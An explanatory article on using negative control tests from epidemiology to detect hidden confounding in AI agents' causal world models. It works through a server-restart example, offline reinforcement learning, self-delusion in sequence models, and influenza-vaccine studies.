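# Negative Control Tests for an AI Agent's Causal World Model

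## How can an agent's model of its own actions be wrong?

An AI agent is a program that takes actions towards a goal, such as repairing a server or placing an order. To choose an action, it uses a causal world model to predict what each possible action will cause. Many agents learn to make these predictions from records of past decisions. These records can mislead because whoever made the decisions often knew something that was not recorded, and that missing factor may also have influenced the result. Epidemiologists have the same problem in studies of drugs and vaccines, and they check for it with negative controls, which are effects they know to be zero. Negative controls can also be used to check an agent's causal world model for errors, but researchers have only recently begun to try such tests on AI systems, mostly in 2026.

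### Causal world models

The phrase "world model" has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models of dynamics, generative video models and learned simulators among the things called world models. Choosing actions depends on a narrower kind, the causal world model, which is whatever an agent uses, explicitly or implicitly, to predict the results of its possible actions.

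Some agents have a separate model of what their actions do. In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) built a planner that simulates each candidate action a few steps ahead, discards any whose predicted consequences break a safety rule, and defers if none remains. The motivating example is a coding agent whose database migration does what the user asked but silently drops a constraint that other services depend on. The harm appears a step or two later, and only a model of consequences could have caught it in time. Other agents have no separate simulator. A language model that picks a command from a list of tools may never write down a prediction, but its choice of "restart" over "wait" still reflects something it has learned about what restarts do.

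### Observation and intervention

P(Y | A) is easy to confuse with P(Y | do(A)). The first is the distribution of an outcome Y in the cases where an action A happened to occur. The second is the distribution of Y if someone carries out A regardless of the circumstances that usually lead to it. An agent needs the second, which is called an interventional prediction.

A causal diagram shows why they can differ. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from a cause to whatever it directly affects. Suppose that an agent learns from company logs whether restarting a failed service shortens the outage. The true diagram is:

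Restart ← Severity → Duration

Severity affects both how long an outage lasts and whether the engineers restart. No arrow runs from restart to duration, because in this invented case restarting has no effect on duration. Restarts and durations will still be correlated in the logs, since both depend on severity. Statisticians call severity a confounder and the route through it a back-door path. If the logs omit severity, it is a hidden confounder.

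To find the effect of do(Restart), one deletes every arrow that points into Restart and leaves the rest of the diagram alone. The decision no longer depends on severity, so the back-door path is gone. With U for the confounder, the two quantities are:

P(y | a) = Σ P(y | a, u) P(u | a)

P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(y | a, u) P(u)

Both sums run over the values of u and differ only in their weights. The first weights each level of severity by how common it is among outages that received the action, and the second by how common it is among all outages.

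### The restart example

Half of the outages are minor and last 20 minutes; half are severe and last 60. Engineers restart the service in 80% of the minor outages and 20% of the severe ones, perhaps because a severe outage sends them straight to a deeper repair. The logs record restarts and durations but not severity. For 1,000 outages the counts are:

| | Restarted | Not restarted |
|---|---|---|
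| Minor outages (20 minutes) | 400 | 100 |
| Severe outages (60 minutes) | 100 | 400 |
| Average duration | 28 minutes | 52 minutes |

The average with a restart is (400 × 20 + 100 × 60) / 500 = 28 minutes. Without one it is (100 × 20 + 400 × 60) / 500 = 52 minutes. An agent that assumes restarting causes this difference will predict that a restart saves 24 minutes. But half of the outages will be minor and half severe whether it always restarts or never does, so the average will be 40 minutes either way.

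Severe outages last 40 minutes longer than minor ones, and they make up 20% of the restarted group and 80% of the other group. The false benefit is therefore 40 minutes times the difference of 0.6, or 24 minutes. In general, the bias from a confounder is proportional to how strongly it affects the outcome and to how unevenly it is split between the cases with the action and the cases without it.

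More logs would not help, because they would only make the estimates of 28 and 52 minutes more precise. Checking predictive accuracy on fresh records from the same logs would not help either. A model that predicts 28 minutes after a restart and 52 otherwise has a mean squared error of 256 on those records, while the causally correct model, which predicts 40 in every case, has an error of 400. The wrong model is more accurate there because a restart is evidence of an outage's severity while engineers choose when to restart. Once the agent restarts in every outage, a restart no longer indicates severity, and the wrong model's error rises to 544 while the correct model's stays at 400.

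The difference of 144 is the square of 12, the gap between the predicted 28 minutes and the true 40. Song and Cai (2026) proved a general version of this in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*. The best predictor that can be fit to observational data has an expected squared error under intervention of at least the squared gap between its predictions and the true interventional averages. They also traced the error through systems of connected modules, such as a retail agent's payment and shipping services. A biased prediction about one module feeds into predictions about the next, and the bias can grow, shrink or cancel out depending on how the modules connect.

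Observational data can still be useful. Madapathi points out that P(Y | A) and P(Y | do(A)) are equal when the agent conditions on the full state and nothing unobserved drives both the action and the outcome. An ordinary predictive model can then learn the right answer from logs, provided they cover the relevant actions and states. If the company had logged severity, the agent would have found 20 minutes for minor outages and 60 for severe ones, with or without a restart.

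A model can also mispredict its own actions for reasons unrelated to confounding. Madapathi trained several models on simulated systems in which the actions were random, so no hidden factor could have influenced them. Planners using these models still chose unsafe actions more often than a planner with access to the true system. The best learned model removed about three quarters of the excess violations of a planner that ignores the effects of its actions on systems with ten variables, and about three fifths on systems with twenty. These errors come from limited data and from how a model represents actions, so better data or a better design can reduce them. More of the same data does not remove hidden confounding.

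### Learning from logged decisions

An agent's model most often becomes confounded through offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from stored records without trying any actions itself. Most methods for estimating how a new policy would perform assume that the old decisions depended only on recorded information. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, argue that this assumption is almost always false when nobody knows how the old decisions were made. Their main example is sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. An undiagnosed heart condition can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and therefore antibiotics, and can also make death more likely. If the hospital record omits the heart condition, the harm it causes will look like an effect of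 late treatment.

*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) gives examples from other fields. Unrecorded road or weather conditions may affect both a driver's braking and the chance of an accident. Past prices may reflect a manager's reading of the market. Doctors withdraw treatment when a dying patient moves to comfort care, and a program that learns from the records without that context may also withdraw it from patients who could recover.

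The problem can persist when software chooses the actions, because many of the software's inputs, though knowable in principle, are missing from the logs. Namkoong and colleagues note that even automated policies in technology firms depend on features that nobody logs, and that complicated software can itself introduce confounding. In the restart example, a script might replace the engineers and restart the service whenever a memory reading falls below some threshold. If the reading isn't saved and also tracks severity, an agent that later learns from the script's logs will credit restarts with much the same false benefit.

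Namkoong and colleagues show that when hidden factors can influence every decision, even a little confounding at each step can produce a bias that grows exponentially with the number of steps. They consider a milder case common, in which an expert makes one early decision using unrecorded information and then follows a standard protocol. For that case, they could compute useful bounds on the error.

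In *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022) constructed pairs of environments that generate identical logs but in which the same new policy has different values. With ten steps and a maximum total reward of 10, the two values can differ by 9.8. A gap that large requires very strong confounding, but weak confounding still leaves a smaller gap, which also grows with the number of steps.

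A second company could have exactly the same restart logs as the first, but with restarts that really do shorten outages. Suppose its engineers toss a coin to decide whether to restart. With a restart, 80% of outages end in 20 minutes and the rest take 60. Without one, 20% end in 20 minutes and the rest take 60. At this company, restarting would cause the average saving of 24 minutes.

World models trained on video or simulated physics can make the same error. Resani and Shi (2026) observe in *Do-JEPA* that training a model to predict what happens next does not reward it for separating what an action caused from what merely accompanied it. To address this, they saved a simulator's state, ran it forward once with the action and once with a reference action, and trained the model on the difference. This reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4% on one existing model, measured in the model's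 internal representation. The method requires running the same moment twice, which is possible in a simulator but not in a real outage.

### When a model treats its own action as evidence

Agents built on language models and other sequence models learn largely from records of what people did. This creates a related error, which *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains with a small game. One box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A sequence model trains on records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

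The model's predictions about the expert are correct. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model assigns probability 1 to the prize being there, so P(prize | box 1) = 1.

When the model plays, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. It then treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, as proof that the prize is in box 1, and predicts success with certainty. It would have done the same with box 2. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention. Opening a box at random gives no evidence about where the prize is, so each location keeps its probability of 1/2, and P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2.

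Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The location of the prize is a confounder in their diagram because it influences both the expert's choice and the result, but they distinguish the problem from observational confounding. One difference is when the error occurs. The restart agent's estimate is wrong before it acts, while the model in the box game has correct probabilities for the expert's play but errs when it applies them to a choice the expert did not make.

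The program can avoid this error by treating its own actions as interventions and everything that comes from outside as evidence. Reinforcement learning ordinarily does this already, because it treats the agent's action as a setting that selects a distribution, not as a random variable to learn from. The causal diagram must also be right. If opening a box determined where the prize would be, certainty would be justified. A model that includes only the frequencies of actions and results, and not the hidden location, cannot distinguish that case from one in which opening the box has no effect on where the prize is.

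*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to language models. A model that is asked about a research paper whose author it does not know may guess a name. The name then becomes part of the text it continues. Confidently stated authors were usually correct in its training data, so the model continues as if the guess were established. This example is an illustration; the experiments used small models on simple games.

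They describe a second error, in which the hidden factor is the player's skill. In a three-round game, a player picks a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, only a third of the winners began with a diamond. A model that imitates winners will therefore tend to open with a heart, although a diamond is the better start for anyone who will play the next two rounds well. In effect, the model predicts that it will play the later rounds like an average player.

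A larger model trained on more of the same records would make both mistakes. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes the self-delusion and reduces the second mistake, and their experiments supported this. They suggest that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant has some of this effect.

How much such feedback helps depends on which actions the agent tries. Suppose the restart agent restarts in every outage and updates its predictions from the results. Its prediction for restarting will rise from 28 minutes to the correct 40. Its prediction for waiting will stay at 52 minutes because it never waits, so half of the false benefit of restarting will remain.

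Chang (2026) argues in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that rewarding good outcomes can even strengthen a mistaken model. In one example, packages fall from red shelves 70% of the time because those shelves stand near a busy loading dock. Far from the dock, packages fall from red shelves only 10% of the time. An agent that avoids red shelves will earn its reward until someone rearranges the warehouse. Chang also tested six language models on 1,360 written problems with causal traps, and GPT-5.2, by now an older model, fell for 3.7% of them. That rate is low, but a written problem contains the facts needed to spot the trap. The restart logs do not record severity, so skill at such problems is only weak evidence about what an agent will conclude from the logs.

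### What competence implies about the model

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem to the effect that a sufficiently capable agent cannot have a badly wrong causal model. The theorem concerns an agent that must make good decisions after an intervention on any of its environment's variables, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows which change has taken place. Its regret is how far its expected score falls short of the best achievable.

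If the agent's regret is zero under all of these changes, then for almost all of the decision tasks studied, its choices determine the full causal diagram and the probabilities of every variable that influences the score. If the regret is small but not zero, the choices determine an approximate model that may lack weak causal links. The errors in the model's probabilities shrink to zero as the regret does.

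The proof shows how to extract the model by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose that 20% of a factory's parts are faulty, and that an agent cannot inspect the parts but scores a point for each one it correctly labels as faulty or sound. At first it should label every part sound. Then someone spoils a random fraction q of the parts, so the faulty fraction becomes q + (1 − q) × 0.2. The best label switches to "faulty" when this reaches 1/2, at q = 3/8. An observer who sees the agent switch at 3/8 can solve for the 20%. With enough well-chosen mixtures of changes, the same method recovers the whole diagram.

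The original theorem covers only tasks such as labelling, in which the agent's decision does not affect the environment, so it excludes restarts. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions do affect the environment.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a companion result for agents that can reliably achieve goals with many steps. An observer can estimate from such an agent's choices how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. If the agent performs optimally on goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1 for a transition with a probability of 1/2 and about 0.006 for one with a probability of 0.001. The second bound is six times the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned about rare events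 at all. The result assumed that the agent sees the full state of its environment, which rules out hidden severity. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed that assumption and allowed for agents that act partly at random.

In all these theorems, competence is the premise and an accurate model is the conclusion. Applying the robustness theorem to a particular agent therefore requires evidence that it performs well across a very large set of changes, and a good record under ordinary conditions is not enough. For example, if restarts do no harm, an agent that restarts in every outage does exactly as well as one that never does, whatever the share of severe outages, so the restart agent has zero regret even though its model is wrong. This does not contradict the theorem, which excludes tasks in which the same policy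 is best in every environment. Once each restart does harm equivalent to 10 minutes of outage, the agent will still restart, because it predicts a saving of 24 minutes, and it will lose the equivalent of 10 minutes every time.

One could test the agent's robustness directly by making the changes and watching what it does, but such experiments may be expensive or dangerous, and they would often reveal the effect of the action anyway. Richens and Everitt add that robustness can be unattainable however much an agent would gain from it, because no agent can learn the causal model from training data that do not determine it. An agent that has only the restart logs is in that position. A language model might get around this by using what it has read elsewhere about servers and restarts, but one could not tell from its performance on ordinary outages whether it had.

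## What is a negative control test, and how does it expose hidden confounding?

An agent that has only the restart logs cannot tell whether restarts shorten outages or just tend to happen during minor ones. One more variable in the logs may be enough to reveal this confounding. A negative control test repeats the main analysis but replaces one part so that the true effect is zero. The replaced part can be the outcome, the action or the set of cases. If the repeat still shows an effect, something other than causation produced it and may have distorted the main result too.

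### Origins

Laboratory scientists routinely use such checks. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a search for compounds that stop bacteria from forming a protective layer called biofilm. Some wells on each plate receive no compound, so biofilm should grow there freely. If it did not, the experimenters would distrust the results for every compound on the plate. In another example, a study of brain stimulation, the accuracy of some volunteers' responses changed significantly even though they received no stimulation. Any change in the stimulated volunteers' accuracy might therefore have had another cause.

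*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) traces the reasoning behind negative controls in epidemiology to Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician who in 1965 listed specificity among the signs that an association is causal. If workers in one trade die unusually often of one disease but not of others, a general difference between those workers and everyone else becomes a less likely explanation. In 1984 the statistician Paul Rosenbaum described how to test for hidden confounding using outcomes, treatments or people where the effect should be absent. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Ted Cohen popularized the term "negative control" in a 2010 paper inspired by laboratory practice.

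Social scientists call a negative control test a placebo test. Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe (2023), in *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, searched seven leading political science journals and found no article that mentioned placebo tests before 2009, but more than 50 in 2021 alone.

### Negative control outcomes

A negative control outcome is a variable that the action cannot affect but the suspected confounder does. The analyst estimates the action's "effect" on it exactly as in the main analysis.

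Eggers and colleagues take many of their examples from Peisakhin and Rozenas's study of the 2014 Ukrainian election. Transmitters in southwest Russia broadcast Russian news into Ukraine, and precincts with a better signal gave more votes to pro-Russian parties. The broadcasts may have persuaded voters, or the signal may have been better where people already sympathized with Russia. Peisakhin and Rozenas therefore repeated the analysis with the share of Russian speakers as the outcome instead of the vote. The broadcasts could not have changed that share, so any remaining association with signal quality would have cast doubt on the main result.

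Suppose that the restart logs also record how many errors the service produced before the engineers decided what to do. Minor outages average 10 errors and severe ones 30. The diagram is:

Restart ← Severity → Early errors

No arrow runs from restart to early errors, because a restart cannot change what happened before it. The restarted outages averaged (400 × 10 + 100 × 30) / 500 = 14 early errors, and the others averaged (100 × 10 + 400 × 30) / 500 = 26. Reading this difference as a causal effect would imply that restarting the service prevents 12 errors that have already occurred. The analyst can therefore see that the two groups of outages differed before any restart, even without a record of severity.

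The test can also distinguish the two companies whose records of restarts and durations were identical. At the company where engineers decide by tossing a coin, both groups average the same number of early errors, apart from chance differences, and the 24-minute saving is real. At the company where severity influences the decision, the averages differ by 12 errors and the apparent saving is not real.

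Early errors work as a control because severity affects them. If the logs had recorded only the day of the week, and severe outages were equally common every day, the test would pass at both companies. The analyst has to know enough about outages to judge whether a variable varies with the suspected confounder.

The no-effect condition is easy to defend when the control precedes the action, but it requires an argument when the control is a later outcome. Eggers and colleagues discuss a study by Dube, Dube and García-Ponce of whether the availability of assault weapons in the United States raised the number of gun murders in nearby Mexican towns. The study used suicides and accidental deaths as control outcomes, on the reasoning that general disorder would raise them too. But weapons from across the border could in principle also affect suicides and accidents, so using these deaths as controls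 requires explaining why the weapons did not affect them.

### Negative control exposures

A negative control exposure takes the place of the action. It cannot affect the outcome, but the suspected confounder influences it much as it influences the action. In the Ukrainian study, the negative control exposure was the signal quality of Russian sports channels, which Peisakhin and Rozenas assumed would not affect votes. If Russian transmitters served sympathetic areas better, a good sports signal should also have been correlated with pro-Russian voting, but it was not.

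For the restart example, suppose that support staff attach a "routine" label to 90% of minor outages and 10% of severe ones, whether or not anyone restarts the service. The engineers never see the label, so it cannot affect how long an outage lasts:

Label ← Severity → Duration

Of the 500 restarted outages, 370 have the label (360 minor and 10 severe), and they last (360 × 20 + 10 × 60) / 370 = 21 minutes on average. The other 130 (40 minor and 90 severe) average 48 minutes. Among the outages without a restart, the averages are 32 minutes with the label and 59 without. The label therefore appears to shorten outages by about 27 minutes in both groups, even though no engineer reads it.

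The analyst makes this comparison separately for outages with and without a restart, to hold the real action fixed. *Negative controls* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023) defines a negative control exposure as a variable that does not affect the outcome except possibly through the real exposure. Its association with the outcome is therefore certain to be spurious only when the real exposure is held fixed.

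Eggers and colleagues give a related reason, which is that the control and the real exposure may share a harmless cause. Suppose that the second company, where restarts really do save 24 minutes, replaces the coin with a rota of two teams. One team restarts the service in 80% of its outages and, independently, labels 80% of them. The other team does each in 20%. The teams handle equally many outages, and the rota has nothing to do with severity, so the estimated saving is still correct. But the label and duration now have a connection through the restart:

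Label ← Team → Restart → Duration

In this version, 68% of labelled outages and 32% of unlabelled ones get a restart. Labelled outages therefore last 36 minutes on average and unlabelled ones 44, so a test that ignores restarts fails even though the main analysis is sound. Restarted outages last 28 minutes on average with or without the label, so the test passes when it compares only those. Eggers and colleagues found that many political scientists condition on the real treatment in such tests, while others do not.

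A failed test is harder to interpret with a control exposure than with a control outcome. The difference in early errors shows directly that the restarted outages were unlike the others. The difference in duration between labelled and unlabelled outages shows only that whatever guided the labelling is also related to duration. If support staff labelled outages by severity but engineers tossed coins to decide whether to restart, the label test would fail even though the restart estimate was correct. To treat a failed label test as evidence of confounding, the analyst has to assume that if severity influences labels, it also influences restarts.

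When the control and the real exposure can be related only through confounding, Eggers and colleagues recommend using the control as an outcome instead. In the original restart example, that means comparing how often the label appears on restarted outages (74%) and on the others (26%), which again shows that the two groups differed.

### Placebo populations

A placebo population is a set of cases in which the action cannot work but the suspected confounder still operates. The action and the outcome stay the same. Peisakhin and Rozenas repeated their analysis on Ukrainians with satellite television, who did not depend on the signal from Russian transmitters. Signal quality was unrelated to support for Russia in this group, as expected if the main comparison was sound.

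Ye, Chen and Zhang (2022), in *The Role of Placebo Samples in Observational Studies*, describe the usual mechanism. The action affects the outcome only through an intermediate step, and the placebo population lacks the link from the action to that step:

Main population: Action → Step → Outcome

Placebo population: Action &nbsp;&nbsp;&nbsp; Step → Outcome

In both populations, a hidden confounder may influence the action and the outcome. Every member of the placebo population has Y(1) = Y(0), meaning the outcome would be the same with or without the action.

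For example, Dow and colleagues studied whether minimum wages and a US tax credit for low-paid workers reduce deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide. College graduates seldom hold minimum-wage jobs or qualify for the credit, so the policies should barely change their death rate from these causes. If graduates nevertheless died less often of these causes in states with generous policies, the likely reason would be some other difference between the states. Dow and colleagues also ran a different kind of test in the same study, using cancer as a control outcome.

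For the restart agent, outages that begin at an outside supplier might serve as a placebo population, because restarting the company's own service could not end them. The test would work only if engineers still restarted more often in minor outages than in severe ones. Otherwise, the bias it is meant to detect would be absent too.

### Effect, bias and sampling error

Eggers and colleagues describe all three kinds of test with one equation. An estimate is the sum of the true average effect δ, the bias b and the sampling error ε:

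estimate = δ + b + ε

The repeated analysis has its own version of each part:

control estimate = δₚ + bₚ + εₚ

With enough logs, sampling error is negligible. The main estimate in the restart example is then 0 − 24 + 0 = −24 minutes, and the estimate for early errors is 0 − 12 + 0 = −12 errors. The analyst sees only the totals and needs assumptions to infer the parts.

The no-effect assumption is that δₚ = 0. Any control estimate too large to be sampling error must then be bias.

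The linked-bias assumptions connect that bias to the main analysis:

- If b = 0, then bₚ = 0.
- If b ≠ 0 in the way the analyst suspects, then bₚ ≠ 0.

Together they define precisely what it means for the two analyses to share a bias structure. Penning de Vries and Groenwold similarly distinguish between what a failed test and a passed test require. A failure counts against the main analysis only if a sound main analysis would have produced an unbiased control estimate. A pass counts in its favour only if a biased main analysis would have produced a biased control estimate. An analyst may have good reason to believe only one of these conditions holds.

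The two biases can differ in size and even in sign. In the restart example they have different units, so subtracting 12 errors from 24 minutes would be meaningless. Using a control to correct an estimate requires stronger assumptions than using it to detect a fault.

Because real data contain sampling error, the analyst also needs a rule for when an analysis fails the test. Commonly, it fails if the 95% confidence interval for the control estimate excludes zero. If the sampling error is calculated correctly, a sound analysis will still fail about 5% of the time, so even a good test gives only probabilistic evidence.

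Negative controls can also check a calculation of how likely chance alone is to produce a result. Eggers and colleagues recount a dispute over whether shark attacks in 1916 cost Woodrow Wilson votes in New Jersey's beach counties. Achen and Bartels had calculated that chance alone would produce such a large drop only about 1% of the time. Fowler and Hall repeated the comparison between coastal and other counties for 593 combinations of state and election year without shark attacks. They found a "significant" effect in 27% of them, compared with the expected 5%. Achen and Bartels had treated counties as independent, but political events often shift votes in neighbouring counties together. Even if their estimate was unbiased, it might have been much less certain than they thought.

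Bots and colleagues recommend planning a test before looking at the results. The analyst draws the causal diagram, lists the unrecorded common causes, collects variables that the action cannot affect, and discards those that do not share the relevant causes. The analyst then writes down the expected direction of bias and what result will count as no effect, and repeats the main analysis using the control.

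### Influenza vaccination in older people

Studies of influenza vaccines show what these tests can find. US authorities began recommending the vaccine for older people in the 1960s, before any trial had measured whether it prevented deaths in that group. Trials that withheld the vaccine then seemed unethical, so researchers relied mainly on medical records. By 2002, a meta-analysis of studies based on these records had put the reduction in deaths from all causes at 50%, according to *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* (Hottes, Skowronski and colleagues, 2011).

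That figure was implausible. Influenza caused at most about a tenth of deaths, so even a vaccine that prevented all of them could not have halved the total. Most of the apparent benefit had to come from fewer deaths from unrelated causes, which suggested that healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated. Epidemiologists call this healthy vaccinee bias.

Jackson and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, tested for it using deaths and hospitalizations outside the influenza season. They followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over during an eight-year period and compared the vaccinated with the unvaccinated. The table gives the relative risks, where 1 means no difference and 0.39 means vaccinated people died at 39% of the rate of the unvaccinated.

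| | Before influenza season | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Hospitalization for pneumonia | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

If the vaccine were effective and the comparison unbiased, the values would have been near 1 before and after the season and lower during it. Instead, the vaccine appeared to work best before influenza was circulating. The bias before the season was large enough to account for all of the apparent benefit during it. Adjusting for recorded diagnoses moved the estimates further from 1, so the diagnosis codes did not capture what made vaccinated people healthier.

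The choice of period mattered because the frailest people die first, so the difference in health between the groups can shrink over time. Earlier researchers had also looked outside the season, often in summer, and had taken the lack of strong protection there as a sign that their estimates were reliable. In the table, the relative risk for pneumonia after the season is close to 1, and its confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.07 includes 1. A test that used only this period and outcome would have missed a bias that was clear a few months earlier.

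Hottes and colleagues repeated the exercise with about 140,000 older people in Manitoba, Canada, in each of six seasons. They counted hospitalizations during five weeks in early autumn, before the annual vaccination campaign began, and grouped people by whether they were vaccinated later. This is like counting errors before a restart, since a vaccine cannot prevent an earlier illness. During those five weeks, people vaccinated that year and in both previous years had 40% lower odds of hospitalization than people vaccinated in none of the three. During the influenza season, their odds were only 23% lower.

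The Manitoba data also suggest that failing health may have kept some previously vaccinated people from getting the vaccine again. People who skipped it after having it two years in a row had 2.45 times the odds of dying before the season, compared with people who were consistently unvaccinated. None of the statistical adjustments that Hottes and colleagues tried removed the bias from this possible confounder.

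More detailed records could allow better adjustment for confounding. In a 2008 study, a team led by Michael L. Jackson found an apparent 40% reduction in pneumonia before the season, which essentially disappeared once they accounted for frailty and illness, according to the medical news publisher MDedge. They could use this negative control to judge whether the new measurements had dealt with the confounding.

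*Effect of influenza vaccination on hospitalizations in persons aged 50 years and older* used the pre-season association as a baseline. Its records covered 10 million person-years at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California. Vaccinated people had fewer hospitalizations for pneumonia and influenza even before the season, but the association strengthened when influenza arrived. The researchers estimated from that change that the vaccine prevented 8.5% of these hospitalizations among people aged 65 and over. Reassuringly, they found no significant effect on hospitalizations for injuries, which a vaccine would not be expected to prevent.

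Even injuries are an imperfect control. *Relative Effectiveness of the MF59-Adjuvanted Influenza Vaccine* (2024) cites evidence that influenza may make older people more likely to be hospitalized with an injury. If so, an effective vaccine would prevent some injuries. The researchers therefore added outcomes such as appendicitis, cataracts and nail disorders.

Some vaccine studies largely pass a negative control test. In *Spotlight influenza*, Baum, Kulathinal and Auranen (2021) studied around a million older people in Finland per season, using hospitalization for respiratory infections from July to September as the control outcome. Before adjustment, vaccinated people had rates 8% to 40% higher than unvaccinated people, the opposite of healthy vaccinee bias, because the vaccinated in Finland were generally frailer. Adjusting for age, sex, previous vaccination, past nights in hospital and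 chronic illness reduced the excess to between 0% and 8%, and five of the seven confidence intervals included no difference. With the same adjustments, the vaccine's estimated effectiveness against laboratory-confirmed influenza ranged from 16% to 48%. Baum and colleagues acknowledged that the control period might understate the confounding because it came after the influenza season.

*Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* (2015), a systematic review, found that nearly half of the studies it covered failed the test because they still showed significant protection outside the influenza season after adjustment.

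### A vaccine as a negative control exposure

Graham, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Adjusting for Confounding From Health-Seeking Behavior and Health Care Access*, used the influenza vaccine as a negative control exposure to test whether differences in how readily people seek medical care distort estimates for COVID-19 vaccines. Among 1,946,943 people in England aged 66 and over, they compared COVID-19 infections between those who had received an influenza vaccine in late 2019 and those who had not. Follow-up ended the day before the COVID-19 vaccination programme began. Nobody had yet received a COVID-19 vaccine through the programme, so the researchers did not need to adjust statistically for COVID-19 vaccination.

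Graham and colleagues assumed that an influenza vaccine has little or no effect on COVID-19. After they adjusted for demographic factors and existing illnesses, the vaccine's apparent effectiveness against COVID-19 was −7.5% (95% confidence interval −10.6% to −4.5%), meaning that vaccinated people had more recorded infections. This may be because people who readily seek care are also more likely to have an infection diagnosed. When they also adjusted for 14 markers of health-seeking behaviour and access to care, such as cancer screening and missed appointments, the estimate moved to −2.1% (−6.0% to 1.7%). The test now passed because the interval included zero, but most of the original bias could remain.

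A Canadian study found a bias in the opposite direction. In *Association of Influenza Vaccination With SARS-CoV-2 Infection and Associated Hospitalization and Mortality*, Hosseini-Moghaddam and colleagues (2022) reported that influenza vaccination was associated with a 22% to 24% lower risk of infection with the COVID-19 virus. A routine health examination before the pandemic was also associated with a lower risk, by 15%. An examination is unlikely to protect against a virus that appeared later, so they concluded that healthy vaccinee bias explained at least part of the vaccine's apparent benefit.

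The bias that Graham and colleagues detected made little difference to the main COVID-19 result. Adding the same 14 markers raised the estimated effectiveness of two doses of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against infection only from 82.8% to 83.1%. The adjustment made more difference for the influenza vaccine, raising its estimated effectiveness against influenza-like illness from −1.5% to 7.1%.

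## What can serve as a negative control for an agent's actions?

In epidemiology, a negative control test checks a set of records and the method that turns them into an estimate. An agent's developers can run the same test on the logs the agent learned from. They can also test the finished causal world model by having it predict an action's effect on something the action cannot affect. An agent's logs contain several possible negative controls, but researchers have tried very few of them on AI systems. The case for the others rests on analogy with epidemiology and economics.

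### Testing the data and testing the model

The difference in early errors in the restart logs (14 with a restart, 26 without) is a fault in the data. Any agent that simply compares the two groups will overrate restarts. But we can't tell from the logs what a particular agent has concluded. It might also have learned what a restart does from manuals, and so predict better than it could from the logs alone. An agent trained on the coin-tossing company's sound logs might still have picked up confounded beliefs from other companies' incident reports.

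To test the model itself, the analyst describes a new outage and asks how many errors the service produced before the decision, supposing that the agent now restarts it. The analyst then asks the same question supposing that the agent does not. Half of all outages are minor and half are severe, so a sound model predicts an average of 20 errors both times. With E for the early error count, it satisfies:

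P(E | do(restart)) = P(E | do(no restart))

A model that reproduces the confounding in the logs answers 14 and 26.

The question has to concern the agent's own action. If the analyst asks about outages that engineers restarted, 14 is the correct answer, because the engineers' choice is evidence about severity, while a choice the agent makes without knowing the severity is not. Ortega and colleagues described the failure to make this distinction as self-delusion. In their game, the location of the prize is a negative control outcome, since opening a box cannot move the prize. A deluded model predicts that the prize is in whichever box it has just opened.

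Asking the two questions of separate copies of the model is safer, because neither answer can then influence the other. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) did this when it used negative controls on language models simulating human users. That work is probably the closest anyone has come to this kind of test.

A model that predicts only durations cannot be tested this way because it makes no prediction for early errors. The analyst could train another model in the same way to predict them, but that would again test the data and the method, not the model that the agent uses. A language model may have learned that a restart cannot change the past, and therefore predict the same number of early errors with and without one, while still predicting durations of 28 minutes with a restart and 52 without. Passing the test would then show little about its duration predictions,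 because they came from different knowledge.

### Variables fixed before the action

Time order guarantees that a restart has no effect on earlier errors, provided they are dated by when they happened, not when the system logged them. The guarantee can also fail if people anticipate the restart. If engineers announce it in advance and customers stop sending requests, the restart will have reduced the errors that came before it.

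Showing that the bias structure is shared requires a separate argument that whatever guided the action also influenced the earlier variable. An earlier value of the outcome is often a good choice, because whatever influences an outcome this week probably influenced it last week too. For an agent that learns from a shop's records whether discounts raise sales, the control would be sales in the week before each discount.

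Economists have long used this control. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) applies it to a study of whether winning the Massachusetts lottery makes people work less. Chance determines which ticket wins, but some people buy more tickets than others, and only half of those surveyed responded. Winners of large prizes, which averaged $20,000 a year, later earned $5,740 a year less than winners of small ones, with a standard error of $1,400. For the year before the lottery, the same analysis gave a difference of $530, with a standard error of $780, so the comparison passed the test.

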